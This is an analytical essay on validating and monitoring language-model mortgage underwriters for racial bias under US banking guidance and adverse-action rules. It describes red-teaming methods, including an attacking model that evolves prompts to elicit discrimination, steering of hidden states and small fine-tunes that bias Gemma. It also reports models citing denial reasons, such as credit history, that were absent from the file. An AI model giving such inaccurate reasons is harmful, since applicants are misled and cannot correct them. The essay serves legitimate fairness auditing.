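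A validator reviewing conceptual soundness had to judge the quality of the design, examine the evidence for the chosen method and variables, and analyse how the main assumptions affected the output. The agencies also wanted the developers' judgements to be consistent with published research. Further research on hidden bias could therefore have changed what counted as a good validation, even if the guidance stayed the same.

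The question about variables might have been enough to fix the prompt in the Gemma experiment. One of its six facts is the applicant's name, which has no bearing on repayment. A validator who asked for evidence supporting each variable would have found none for the name, and the bank could have deleted it without knowing anything about hidden states. This approach works less well for pay slips, bank statements and letters, which are the main reason to use a language model. Names appear throughout these documents, as do neighbourhoods and universities, which can also signal race.

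The agencies also asked for sensitivity analysis where it suited the model. The validator makes small changes to the inputs and parameter values and checks that the output stays within an expected range. For example, if an extra $100 of annual income raised an applicant's credit score from 615 to 680, the model would probably be faulty. The Federal Reserve and OCC also recommended stress testing with extreme values to find out where a model becomes unreliable.

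Gemma's result depends on what the validator changes:

- **The name.** This is a small change to an input, and it made almost no difference.
- **The prompt.** A rewritten prompt is a change to an input, or to the design if the bank regards its instructions as part of the model. It produced a large racial gap in some runs.
- **The parameters.** A very small amount of fine-tuning made the model biased.
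- **The hidden states.** These are intermediate results, so they are neither inputs nor parameters. But adding a fixed vector at one layer is much like giving that layer 3,840 extra parameters, so steering arguably counts. At a strength of 40 it would be closer to a stress test.

The failures on this list are less serious than they look. An ordinary sensitivity analysis changes each value slightly in both directions, whereas Tripathy and Buckmann trained the correction to discriminate and searched for prompts that would produce discrimination. Similar effort could spoil a conventional scorecard, perhaps by changing only the weight on the applicant's postcode. Still, the 2011 text offered a sensible way to use such results. Management was supposed to plan its response, which could include limiting the model's use, for instance by ruling out untested prompts.

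### What the 2026 guidance asks instead

The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies covers conceptual soundness in one paragraph, describing it as assessing and documenting a model's design, construction and developmental testing. The agencies add that for some models it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures" or benchmarking (comparison with other models) than to evaluate the underlying theory. Their section on validation doesn't mention sensitivity analysis or published research. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, says the agencies also put less emphasis on separating validators from the people who build the models.

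The agencies do not define "interpretability measures", so the term could cover several methods. Validators of machine-learning scorecards often use Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a score. They can usually calculate these from inputs and outputs alone, so a bank could use an interpretability measure without examining the model's hidden states. For Gemma with its original prompt, Shapley values would presumably give the name a contribution close to zero, which would be accurate but would miss the vulnerability.

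A bank might also ask the model to write out its reasoning and count that as interpretability. In their study of hospital notes, Ahsan and Wallace changed a model's internal representation of a patient's race and found that the model did not mention race in its written reasoning as a factor in the resulting assessment. Difference vectors, steering and sparse autoencoders would also count as interpretability measures. The new wording therefore encourages a representational audit more clearly than anything in the 2011 text, but a bank can satisfy it with a much weaker test.

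Because the 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, a bank would apply all this to a language model underwriter only by analogy. It could choose which parts to borrow, and it could also borrow from the withdrawn 2011 guidance. Many banks built their internal policies on the 2011 guidance, so some probably still require validators to run a sensitivity analysis. That may not last, since Orrick suggests that banks revise policies that were based on the older, more prescriptive expectations. The OCC withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk management along with the 2011 guidance, so examiners have lost that reference too.

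The withdrawn text was more useful for this problem. A validator who followed it would have had to consider the effects of small changes to the model, and the unequal decisions appeared after such changes.

### The review and the audit compared

A representational audit is one kind of test, while a conceptual soundness review is a judgement about a whole model. The audit could therefore supply evidence for the review, but the two differ in several ways:

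| | Conceptual soundness review | Representational audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Question asked** | Do the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose? | Do the hidden states contain racial information, and can it change a decision? |
| **Evidence accepted** | Development documents, test results, comparison with other models, interpretability measures | Difference vectors, the effects of steering or of removing a signal, placebo comparisons |
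| **Pass mark** | The validator's judgement, under the bank's own policy | None agreed |
| **Access needed** | Documents and test results, plus whatever the vendor will share | The model's parameters, and the ability to read and alter hidden states while it runs |
| **Who can do it** | The bank's validators or an outside firm | Specialists in language models, at the bank, the vendor or an outside firm |

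Access makes the largest practical difference. A lack of expertise is probably easier to fix. Tripathy and Buckmann ran Gemma with a widely used free software library, so a bank with an open-weight model would mainly need someone who knew the methods and their weaknesses. Many validators have a background in statistics and could learn the methods.

Supervisors have never set a pass mark for conceptual soundness, so the lack of one for internal representations is a weaker objection than it first seems. They left banks to choose their own thresholds for acceptable error. But a bank choosing a threshold for a scorecard can use years of data on how prediction errors lead to losses. No comparable data link the length of a difference vector, or the strength of a push, to the number of applicants a model later treats unfairly.

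### Whether a validator needs to know why a model is fair

Suppose one scorecard has no variable for race, and another takes 30 points from Black applicants in one line and returns the 30 points in another. The two produce the same scores, so a matched-pair test could not distinguish them. A validator who read the second scorecard would strike out both lines at once, because anyone who later removed only one of them would create a 30-point gap.

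Tripathy and Buckmann think Gemma is more like the second scorecard, in that training suppressed the influence of race on decisions without removing the racial information. If they are right, the model's equal treatment of applicants depends on the bank not disturbing that suppression when it changes the prompt or the parameters. A validator should want to know this, because identifying assumptions and limitations is a large part of a conceptual soundness review, and this assumption would be hard to guess from the approval rates.

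The comparison with the scorecard is limited because the two cancelling lines have no legitimate purpose and the validator can delete them. A language model learns from ordinary text, in which some names appear more often with some places, churches, sports and histories. Any model that processes names competently will pick up some of these associations, so its average hidden states for two racially distinct groups of names will differ. All three models in the experiment showed such a difference. A test that every capable model fails does not help a bank choose between models or decide whether to use one. It is also unclear that a bank should prefer a model without this information, since the work of Sun and colleagues suggests that safeguards against bias may depend on it.

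A validator could make steering strengths easier to interpret by comparing race with something related to credit. The method that produced the racial difference vector would also work on pairs of applications that differ by one credit score band. The validator could then steer the model with each vector and compare the strengths needed to turn half the approvals into denials. If it took a strength of 2 with the credit score vector and 30 with the racial vector, race would appear to be a faint influence that had to be heavily amplified. Similar strengths would be much more alarming. Tripathy and Buckmann do not describe such a comparison. It would not settle whether steering reveals the influence of race or merely damages the model, but a credit committee could understand the result.

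A validation report should include a finding if the validator can show that the model stops treating applicants equally under changes the bank might plausibly make. The mere presence of racial information in the hidden states probably does not deserve a finding. The report could record, for example, that the model treated matched pairs equally under one named prompt and one version of the parameters, and that nobody has established this for any other combination. A validator could write this after a few behavioural tests. A representational audit might help explain why equal treatment is fragile or suggest where to look for failures, but the finding would not depend on the audit.

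### Unfairness that costs the bank nothing

A model risk department will act on a finding, even a well-supported one, only if it counts as a risk. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced that year's guidance, described model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs, which could include financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies defines it as the potential for "adverse financial consequences".

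Unfair lending does not always have such consequences for the lender. Suppose a bank has enough money for 1,000 mortgages and receives 1,500 applications from people who would all repay. If its model wrongly rejects 50 Black applicants, the bank lends to 50 other applicants instead and earns the same profit. Only the people it wrongly rejected are harmed. On a literal reading of the 2026 definition, the model risk is zero unless someone discovers the unfair rejections.

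The definition refers to potential consequences, and a bank that discriminates may have to pay compensation, fines and legal fees if someone finds out. A validator can therefore reasonably describe a racial gap as a financial risk. But the size of that risk depends on how likely the bank is to get caught, which is an odd basis for deciding how seriously to take a discriminatory model. This basis also works poorly for an internal vulnerability, because the bank has to estimate the chance that a change will cause unequal decisions before it can estimate the chance that anyone will notice them.

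The agencies may not have meant to exclude unfairness. Their introduction mentions flawed financial decisions "among other types of risk events", and refusing a loan to someone who would repay it is a flawed decision. The 2011 definition was not much better for applicants, since its examples all concerned harm to the bank. Neither guidance mentions fair lending. (The term "discriminatory power" in the 2011 text is a statistical measure of how well a model separates good risks from bad ones.) Harm to applicants could have counted as a risk to the bank's reputation, but the Federal Reserve announced in June 2025 that it would remove reputational risk from its examination programmes.

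The narrower definition has less effect on how much work a validator does. Under the 2026 guidance, the rigour of a validation depends partly on the model's materiality, which reflects its purpose and its importance to the bank's decisions. A model that decided most of a bank's mortgages would be highly material whether or not anyone regarded unfairness as a risk. The definition matters more after the validation, when the department has to decide whether it or the compliance team is responsible for a racial vulnerability.

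A bank can avoid the difficulty when it writes the model's statement of purpose, which the agencies regard as the usual starting point for development. If the statement requires the model to treat applicants equally regardless of race, an unequal decision is a failure to perform as intended, and the validator can report it without estimating a loss. For language models, the bank can also draw on the OCC examiner framework, which, according to Morrison Foerster, suggests that a bank consider "customer and financial impact" when it classifies a use of AI. This wording separates harm to customers from harm to the bank. An OCC examiner may therefore have a better basis for asking about unfairness in a language model than in a scorecard, even though the guidance covers scorecards and excludes language models.

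### Models bought from vendors

This section has so far assumed that the validator has the model's parameters. A bank that buys a closed model usually gets no access to them, so it cannot record or alter the model's hidden states. An examiner who visits the bank cannot do so either, because the bank has no parameters to provide. The company that sold the bank its mortgage software may also lack them, if it built the product on another developer's model.

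In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to expect vendors to provide evidence of how they developed a product, test results, and a clear account of its limitations and of where its use might cause problems. A vendor that knew its model treated racial groups equally only under certain prompts would have had to disclose this to meet that standard. Where a bank could not see the code, the agencies expected it to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. In their 2026 guidance, the agencies still want banks to understand the model, but they don't list what vendors should provide or suggest how banks can make up for missing information.

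Tripathy and Buckmann want model providers to be more open about internal states, and a bank could ask in its contract for the results of a representational audit. Without an agreed method, however, the vendor could choose the settings that made its model look safest. An audit by an outside firm with confidential access to the parameters would be more credible. A small bank might lack the bargaining power to get either kind of audit. It could choose an open-weight model instead, but it would then have to decide how much predictive accuracy, if any, to give up for the ability to inspect the model.

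A validator without access to the parameters can still test a model's recommendations for bias. Four finance researchers at Lehigh University and Babson College ran an audit of this kind, and its abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*. They used real loan applications and experimentally varied the applicants' race and credit scores. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. Varying the credit score as well as race lets a validator express a racial gap as the number of credit score points that would cancel it out.

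Some vendors return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. The validator can then calculate the margin between approval and denial for each application. This makes the matched-pair test more sensitive, because the validator can compare margins even in pairs where both applications get the same decision. If the margins differ consistently by race, the bank could find the problem before it changes many decisions.

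For benchmarking, the bank could run the same applications through its conventional scorecard. To use invented figures again, the language model might deny 4 per cent of the White applicants and 9 per cent of the Black applicants whom the scorecard would approve. The validator would then look for a reason in those files. Close agreement between the models would be less informative, because the scorecard may be biased too. The 2011 text warned that a good match with a benchmark can falsely reassure a bank.

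Sensitivity analysis of the prompt is probably the most valuable substitute, and the Gemma study provides material for it. Tripathy and Buckmann began their search with the ordinary prompt and six others, each designed to draw out a bias in a different way without asking for one. One told the model not to correct for demographic disparities, which a compliance officer would surely reject. Others sound more like something a cautious credit department might write. One added a second review that could turn an approval into a denial but never the reverse. Another told the model to approve only textbook applications, and a third described the lender's past losses on borrowers who did not fit the usual pattern. The draft does not report the racial gap for each starting prompt alone, but a validator could measure it in an afternoon.

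Repeating the whole search would take longer but would still need little compute. In each of seven rounds, the attacking model wrote two new versions of each surviving prompt and the researchers kept the best three, for a total of roughly 50 prompts. If each of the 75 samples used to score a prompt was a pair of applications, the search and the final tests needed about 10,000 one-letter answers from the underwriting model. The scoring used approval probabilities, so a validator who could see only decisions would need more applications to detect the same gap.

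A vendor's refusal to share the parameters therefore hinders the validator less than it might seem, because the most worrying result in the Gemma study came from prompts and approval rates. But a search of this kind can only show that a vulnerability exists; it can't rule one out. The study's four runs used the same model and method but produced very different gaps. A validator who had done only the run with the smallest gap might have reported that the model was sound.

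## Whether monitoring would catch unfairness after a prompt or model change

A validation report describes a model as it was when tested. If the bank later rewrites the prompt, fine-tunes the model or receives a vendor update, the report may no longer describe the model that decides on loans. Ongoing monitoring covers this later period, so it has the best chance of any existing check of detecting when an internal vulnerability leads to unequal decisions.

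### What the agencies ask banks to watch

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI, so a bank would apply its advice on monitoring to a language model only by choice. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies describe two checks. Ongoing monitoring tests whether a model still works as intended when the bank's business, customers or data change, or when the market changes. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual defaults. If the results fall outside limits the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

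The changes on that list all happen outside the model. That list suits a scorecard, whose weights stay fixed while the economy and the applicants change. Such drift usually builds up over months, so a quarterly report can track it. In the Gemma experiment, only the instructions changed, while the applicants were of the same kind throughout. A new prompt affects the next application, and a quarterly report might arrive after thousands of decisions.

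Outcomes analysis is slower still, because a mortgage can take years to default. It also covers only approved loans, because the bank never learns whether a denied applicant would have repaid. If a new prompt led the model to deny creditworthy Black applicants, the record of defaults could still look healthy. The bank might eventually notice that its Black borrowers defaulted less often than its White ones, which can be a sign that Black applicants had to meet a higher standard, but it might have changed the prompt several times by then.

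A bank would probably also watch its overall approval rate, but this can hide a large gap between groups. The worst prompt in Tripathy and Buckmann's search approved 37.6 per cent of White-name applications and 10.0 per cent of Black-name ones. With equal numbers from each group, the overall rate would be 23.8 per cent, compared with 27.2 per cent in the main experiment. An analyst could easily attribute that fall of 3.4 percentage points to a weaker batch of applicants.

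Research on training also suggests that a model's performance is not a reliable guide to its fairness. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) followed a family of models through initial training and found that gender biases could emerge suddenly and did not always follow common performance measures. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), models trained repeatedly on machine-written text developed wider gaps between demographic groups while getting better at predicting text. Neither study involved loans, but their findings are reasons to monitor fairness separately from accuracy.

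### Which changes would trigger a new validation

The agencies say that the timing and frequency of validation vary with several factors, including the "frequency and scope of model changes", but they do not list any events after which a bank should validate a model again. The bank therefore has to decide what counts as a change.

Fine-tuning should be easy to recognize as a model change, since it alters the model's parameters. A bank might still approve a very small update with little scrutiny, as routine maintenance. The Gemma result is a good reason not to, because training 5,888 parameters was enough to bias a model with 12 billion.

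A new prompt is more likely to escape notice. Rewriting it counts as a model change if the bank treats the prompt as part of the model, but if the bank treats it as something like an office manual, a credit officer might edit it without telling the validators. One passage in the 2026 guidance supports treating the prompt as part of the model. When a bank customises a vendor's model for its own business, the agencies consider it sound practice to document, justify and evaluate the adjustments as part of validation. A prompt that turns a general chatbot into a mortgage underwriter is a large adjustment.

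The hardest case is a vendor's silent update, because the bank may not know about it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models over the internet. All nine offered versioned model names, such as dated ones, but only five documented how to stay on a fixed version, and only two listed which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine gave outsiders enough information to verify that the model they were using was the one described in its safety documents. A company can also change a model's behaviour without changing its parameters, by editing hidden instructions, adding a filter or routing requests to a different model.

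Such changes can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had stayed the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies using these models test each update before adopting it, as they would with any other software. This works only if the vendor lets the bank keep the old version while it tests the new one, so the bank would need to secure that right in its contract.

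A bank can also check for silent updates itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent models the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary a little between requests, but a lasting shift in their averages indicates that something has changed. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. At the prices the researchers used, hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year. They monitored 189 commercial services for over four months and detected 37 changes, 34 of them in services running open-weight models. A bank that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company therefore can't assume the model will stay the same, although a bank that runs its own copy can control when it changes.

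The method needs probabilities that only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace returned. Low-rank adaptation was also hard to detect with any of the methods they compared. An alarm does not show whether the change affected fairness, so a bank could use it only as a signal to run a fairness test.

### Evidence that ordinary changes affect fairness

A racial gap can open without deliberate sabotage. The best evidence that ordinary wording matters in lending is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), by Bowen, Stein and colleagues at Lehigh and Babson. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo each of 1,000 real mortgage applications six times, varying the stated race (Black or white) and the credit score (640, 715 or 790). In the August 2025 version of the paper, the model was 8.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approval for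 a Black applicant than for an otherwise identical white one, and it recommended interest rates 35 basis points higher.

The researchers then told the model, before each question, "You should use no bias in making this decision". The approval gap disappeared and the interest-rate gap fell to 14 basis points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law worked less well, removing about 70 per cent of the approval gap and 30 per cent of the rate gap.

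This is encouraging for a bank that wants to fix a model, but it also means that approvals may stay equal only because of one sentence, which someone could delete while shortening the prompt. The sentence also lowered the average rate recommended for white applicants by about 11 basis points, so even a change meant to improve fairness would need a full round of tests. The result may not hold for other models. When Agarwal and colleagues added anti-bias instructions to Llama's prompt, its average denial gap went from 12.0 points to between 5.6 and 14.1, depending on the wording.

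These effects are large partly because Bowen and colleagues stated race explicitly. When they used typically Black or white names instead, the approval gap was only 1.3 points, much closer to the near-equality in the Gemma experiment, which also used names.

Even the layout of an application may affect how fairly a model treats men and women. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, gave ten models loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States in several formats, such as a list of labelled values or an ordinary sentence. They measured the gap in approval rates between men and women whom the data classed as creditworthy. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt produced gaps of more than 10 percentage points for some formats in the Ghanaian data. But the researchers tested on about 120 Ghanaian applicants, so chance could account for some of this, and on the German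 data even random guessing produced a gap of 38 points.

In hiring, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that changing a job advertisement's wording from inclusive to subtly exclusionary lowered six models' scores for candidates of every racial group. Under the inclusive wording, white candidates scored lower than the others. The gaps depended on stating each candidate's race, so this too is stronger evidence about explicit signals than about names.

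Concern about fine-tuning began with safety in general. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on harmless, widely used sets of instructions and answers. Both models then complied with more harmful requests. After training on one such set, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers with the highest harmfulness rating to 31.8 per cent of 330 test requests. Mixing 500 safety examples into the training reduced this to 19.7 per cent, but the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning. The researchers suggested that the model may lose some of its earlier safety training, or that training it to be helpful may work against training it to refuse.

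These models are now old, and refusing to help a criminal is a different skill from treating mortgage applicants equally. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing fairness in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary conversations, using four methods that need little computing power, and kept 235 variants for analysis. They then asked each variant thousands of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. For some questions, the text did not contain the answer, so the correct reply was "unknown". Accuracy on those questions fell by 13 percentage points or more in a quarter of the variants. When the text did contain the answer, race and disability were the only categories in which the models became both less accurate and more biased.

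The loss of fairness varied by method and model. One of the four methods caused no significant loss, and low-rank adaptation generally caused less than the two methods that trained an artificial opening to the prompt. Among the models, Qwen lost the least fairness. The number of passes through the training data made no consistent difference, so a bank could not assume that a short round of training was safe. Models tended to deteriorate most in the categories where they started out fairest, which is a little worrying for a bank whose model has just passed a matched-pair test.

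Other results are more reassuring. In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), nine small models were fine-tuned on commonsense questions, and bias rose by up to about 20 per cent in the smallest, while the larger ones stayed nearly balanced. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), fine-tuning was significantly fairer than prompting with examples in 72.2 per cent of comparisons. In the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, a version of Llama fine-tuned for finance had an average denial gap of 8.8 points, compared with 12.0 for the general version.

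So fine-tuning can make a model more fair or less fair, and the size of the training run does not predict the result. None of these studies fine-tuned a model on a lender's own files and compared matched pairs before and after, which is the experiment a bank would most want.

### How many applications it takes to detect a gap

Suppose a bank does monitor approval rates by race. Whether it notices a gap depends on how big the gap is and how many people apply. The matched-pair test is a useful benchmark because it is so precise. With N pairs, of which b favoured only the White name and c only the Black name, the standard error of the gap, or its typical chance error, is:

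standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = √(22 − 4/1,500) / 1,500 ≈ 0.0031

The standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. If the 1,500 White-name and 1,500 Black-name applications had come from unrelated people with the same approval rates, it would have been about 1.6 points, five times as large. Pairing removes the variation in income, credit score and loan size between applicants. To get the same precision from unrelated people, the bank would need about 27 times as many applications.

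Live applicants do not come in pairs. A standard approximation gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance, or power, of detecting a gap that does exist. For approval rates of 37.6 and 10.0 per cent, this gives:

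n = 7.84 × (0.2346 + 0.0900) / 0.276² ≈ 34

The table shows the formula's results for all four prompts from the Gemma search. The last column is calculated for a hypothetical bank that receives 100 applications a month from each group.

| Run | White and Black approval rates (per cent) | Applicants needed per group | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6 and 10.0 | 34 | 10 days |
| 2 | 24.4 and 2.8 | 36 | 11 days |
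| 3 | 15.6 and 7.8 | 263 | Under 3 months |
| 4 | 19.6 and 17.8 | About 7,350 | 6 years |

Live monitoring could therefore catch the two largest gaps within two weeks, if someone checked the results that often. Detecting the third would take most of a quarter. That gap came from the "Professional Pedigree" prompt, the one a compliance officer might well approve. The model would probably be replaced before the fourth gap was detected.

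Real monitoring would be harder than this. The formula assumes the two groups have similar finances, but US lenders already deny Black applicants more often. A bank would have to adjust for income and credit history, or compare the gap before and after the change, and either step adds uncertainty. A small lender with five Black applicants a month would need about seven months to detect even the largest gap.

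Rerunning the matched-pair test avoids most of these problems. The bank can run it before a new prompt or model goes live, so no applicant is harmed while the bank collects data. With 1,500 pairs, the test has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 1.8 points, provided that changing the name changes the decision in no more than about 6 per cent of pairs. Under Gemma's original prompt, the decision changed in 1.5 per cent of pairs. At $3 per million tokens, the input price Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1, the 3,000 applications would cost about $2 if they were short (200 tokens each) and about $90 if they were full loan files (10,000 tokens each).

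An inexpensive test after every prompt or model change would catch large fairness failures without anyone examining the model's hidden states. This weakens the case for making audits of those states part of routine monitoring.

The bank's test should vary other signals of race as well as names, because pairs that differ only in name will miss a model that responds to neighbourhoods, as three of the four models in the audit by Agarwal and colleagues did. The test should also include plenty of borderline applicants, since a name would rarely change an obvious approval or denial. Bowen and colleagues found an approval gap of 13.3 points among applicants with low credit scores, compared with 8.5 among those with average scores.

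A bank that tests 20 changes a year at the 5 per cent level should also expect about one false alarm by chance, which it can check with fresh pairs. Some models also give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites earlier work in which a version of a commercial model gave a different answer 2.8 or 7.0 per cent of the time when researchers asked again. At 7 per cent, this randomness alone would reduce the test's power to detect a 1.8-point gap to slightly below 80 per cent. The bank could estimate how much of this noise to expect by submitting some applications twice.

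### When the bank does not know applicants' race

US mortgage lenders collect applicants' race so that they and the government can check for discrimination, but lenders are not allowed to use it to decide on loans. For most other consumer credit, such as car loans and credit cards, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race. A card issuer therefore cannot directly compare approval rates by race, however many applications it receives.

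Lenders and regulators often estimate race instead. A common method combines the applicant's surname with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood to give a probability that the person belongs to each group. Some of these estimates will be wrong, and if the errors are random they make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people a bank classes as Black are Black and the rest are White, while 95 per cent of those it classes as White are White and the rest are Black. (These figures are invented.) The measured gap is then:

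measured gap = true gap × (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = true gap × 0.75

The 27.6-point gap would appear as 20.7 points, which is still easy to detect. The 1.8-point gap would appear as 1.35 points, and the bank would need about 13,000 applicants in each group to detect it, up from 7,350.

The errors are unlikely to be random. A Black applicant with a surname more common among White people, living in a mostly White area, is easy to misclassify and may also differ in income from other Black applicants. These errors can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. A language model may also respond to the same names and neighbourhoods that the bank uses to estimate race. The estimated gap could then measure the model's response to those signals quite well but be a poor measure of how Black applicants as a whole fared.

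A matched-pair test does not need data on anyone's race, because the tester invents the applicants and chooses the signals of race. For a card issuer or car lender, it may be the only fairness test that works equally well before and after a change. The lender would still need live data to find out how many real applicants a faulty prompt had affected, and if it had to estimate their race, the count would be rough.

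## Whether a lender can state the true reasons for a denial

Validation and monitoring compare groups of applicants, and the bank normally keeps the results to itself. The adverse-action notice is the only one of the four checks that reaches the applicant. If the reasons in it are wrong, the applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong problem. A lender could also turn someone down because of their race and cite their debts in the notice.

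### What the notice must contain

Regulation B requires the stated reasons for a denial to be specific and to be the main ones. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this part of the regulation, requires them to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or why that matters. Lenders don't have to give a set number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

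A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system scored when it explains a denial. It must not leave out a main reason, even one with no obvious connection to creditworthiness. When a person makes the decision, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed in the file. A language model underwriter fits neither description well, because it has no list of scored factors and no one has to review the application.

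*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces these rules to two purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and it wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short and be able to correct errors. An inaccurate reason defeats both purposes.

### The withdrawn circulars on algorithms

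The CFPB used to have guidance for cases like this one. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Shanklin and colleagues summarise it as confirming that the duty to give accurate reasons applied fully to such decisions. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the agency's sample denial forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, a list on its website, lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

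The withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2025) covered dozens of documents and did not single out either circular as wrong. The CFPB said it now wanted to issue guidance only when it was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. It was also cutting its enforcement to what the law required, and it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on nonbinding guidance. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

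The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation all remain in force. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the 2026 amendment to Regulation B did not change the notice requirements. A lender that uses a language model has the same duty it had in 2022. However, there is no longer a plain official statement that complexity is no excuse, and the CFPB is less likely to check. Other federal agencies and the states share much of the enforcement work.

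### Reasons from a scorecard

A conventional scorecard makes the duty fairly easy to meet. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for choosing reasons. In the first, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. In the second, it uses the average for all applicants. Suppose a scorecard has four factors and a pass mark of 200, and an applicant scores 170. (The figures are invented.)

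| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 55 | 60 | 5 | 85 | 30 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 30 | 52 | 22 | 56 | 26 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 45 | 48 | 3 | 52 | 7 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 42 | 2 | 44 | 4 |
| **Total** | **170** | **202** | **32** | **237** | **67** |

The main reason is the debt-to-income ratio under the first method and payment history under the second. Both answers are acceptable, so even a scorecard doesn't give a single true list of reasons. But the lender calculates both from the points that produced the denial, and anyone with the scorecard can check the subtraction.

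A language model's margin between approval and denial is a single number, but the model does not calculate it by adding separate amounts for income, credit score and so on. The effect of a high loan-to-value ratio, for example, might depend on the applicant's income, the county and the wording of the instructions. Because a lender has no separate amounts to compare, it must either ask the model to explain the denial or estimate the reasons by changing the application and seeing how the result changes.

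### Reasons that changed with the neighbourhood

The best evidence on what happens when a lender asks a model for its reasons comes from an audit by Agarwal and colleagues. They started with real mortgage applications that lenders in five states had denied, all from census tracts where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30 per cent were Asian. They paired each application with a version that moved it to a mostly White tract with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. They then gave both versions in all 8,373 pairs to four models under four prompts, for a total of 267,936 evaluations.

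The applicant's income, debts and loan were identical in both versions. Only two lines differed. One gave the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area, which the researchers had matched to within 10 per cent. The other gave the tract's minority population as a percentage, so the models did not have to infer anything about race from an address. A lender that left out the minority percentage might find smaller gaps.

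With no anti-bias instruction, Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-tract version significantly more often in all 15 combinations of state and group. The 20.6-point gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama denied 54.7 per cent of minority-tract versions and 34.0 per cent of White-tract versions. A version of Llama fine-tuned for finance had significant gaps in 13 combinations, and Qwen2.5-7B had them in 11. Mistral-7B had only two, of 1.3 and 2.3 points.

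A lender that checked only Mistral's decisions would have missed a much larger disparity in its reasons for denial. Agarwal and colleagues compared the reason codes in pairs where a model had denied both versions of an application. For Hispanic tracts in New York, Mistral gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the White-tract version. It chose "other" for 51.3 per cent of the minority-tract versions and 7.7 per cent of the White-tract ones, or about 40 and 6 of 78 applications. An applicant can't fix or dispute "other", and Agarwal and colleagues think that giving it without explanation comes close to breaching the requirement for specific reasons.

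The remaining models showed different patterns. In the same New York group, Llama cited collateral for 39.7 per cent of minority-tract versions and 25.4 per cent of White-tract ones, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same. The finance model cited credit history in 52.6 per cent of its denials for Black tracts in Georgia and in 45.9 per cent for their White counterparts. The racial gap is worrying, but for the purposes of the notice the 45.9 per cent is just as bad, because the prompt contained no credit history.

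Qwen often cited an incomplete application as a reason for denial. This is partly true, since the file had no credit score, but the CFPB does not allow lenders to give this reason when they have enough information to make a decision and do so. Qwen also gave between 4.5 and 6.0 reasons on average, more than the CFPB considers helpful.

Agarwal and colleagues then compared the models' codes with those the real lenders had reported. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of codes on both lists by the number on either. If a lender cited collateral and credit history, and a model cited collateral, insufficient cash and "other", the similarity would be 0.25, because one of the four codes appears on both lists. With no anti-bias instruction, the averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. A poor match was likely because the real lenders had seen credit scores and bank balances that the models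 had not. Three of the models matched slightly less well on the minority-tract version, the one the lender had received, and this is harder to explain. The differences were small, at most 0.023 on average, but they suggest that most of the models' extra reasons were not ones the lender had found.

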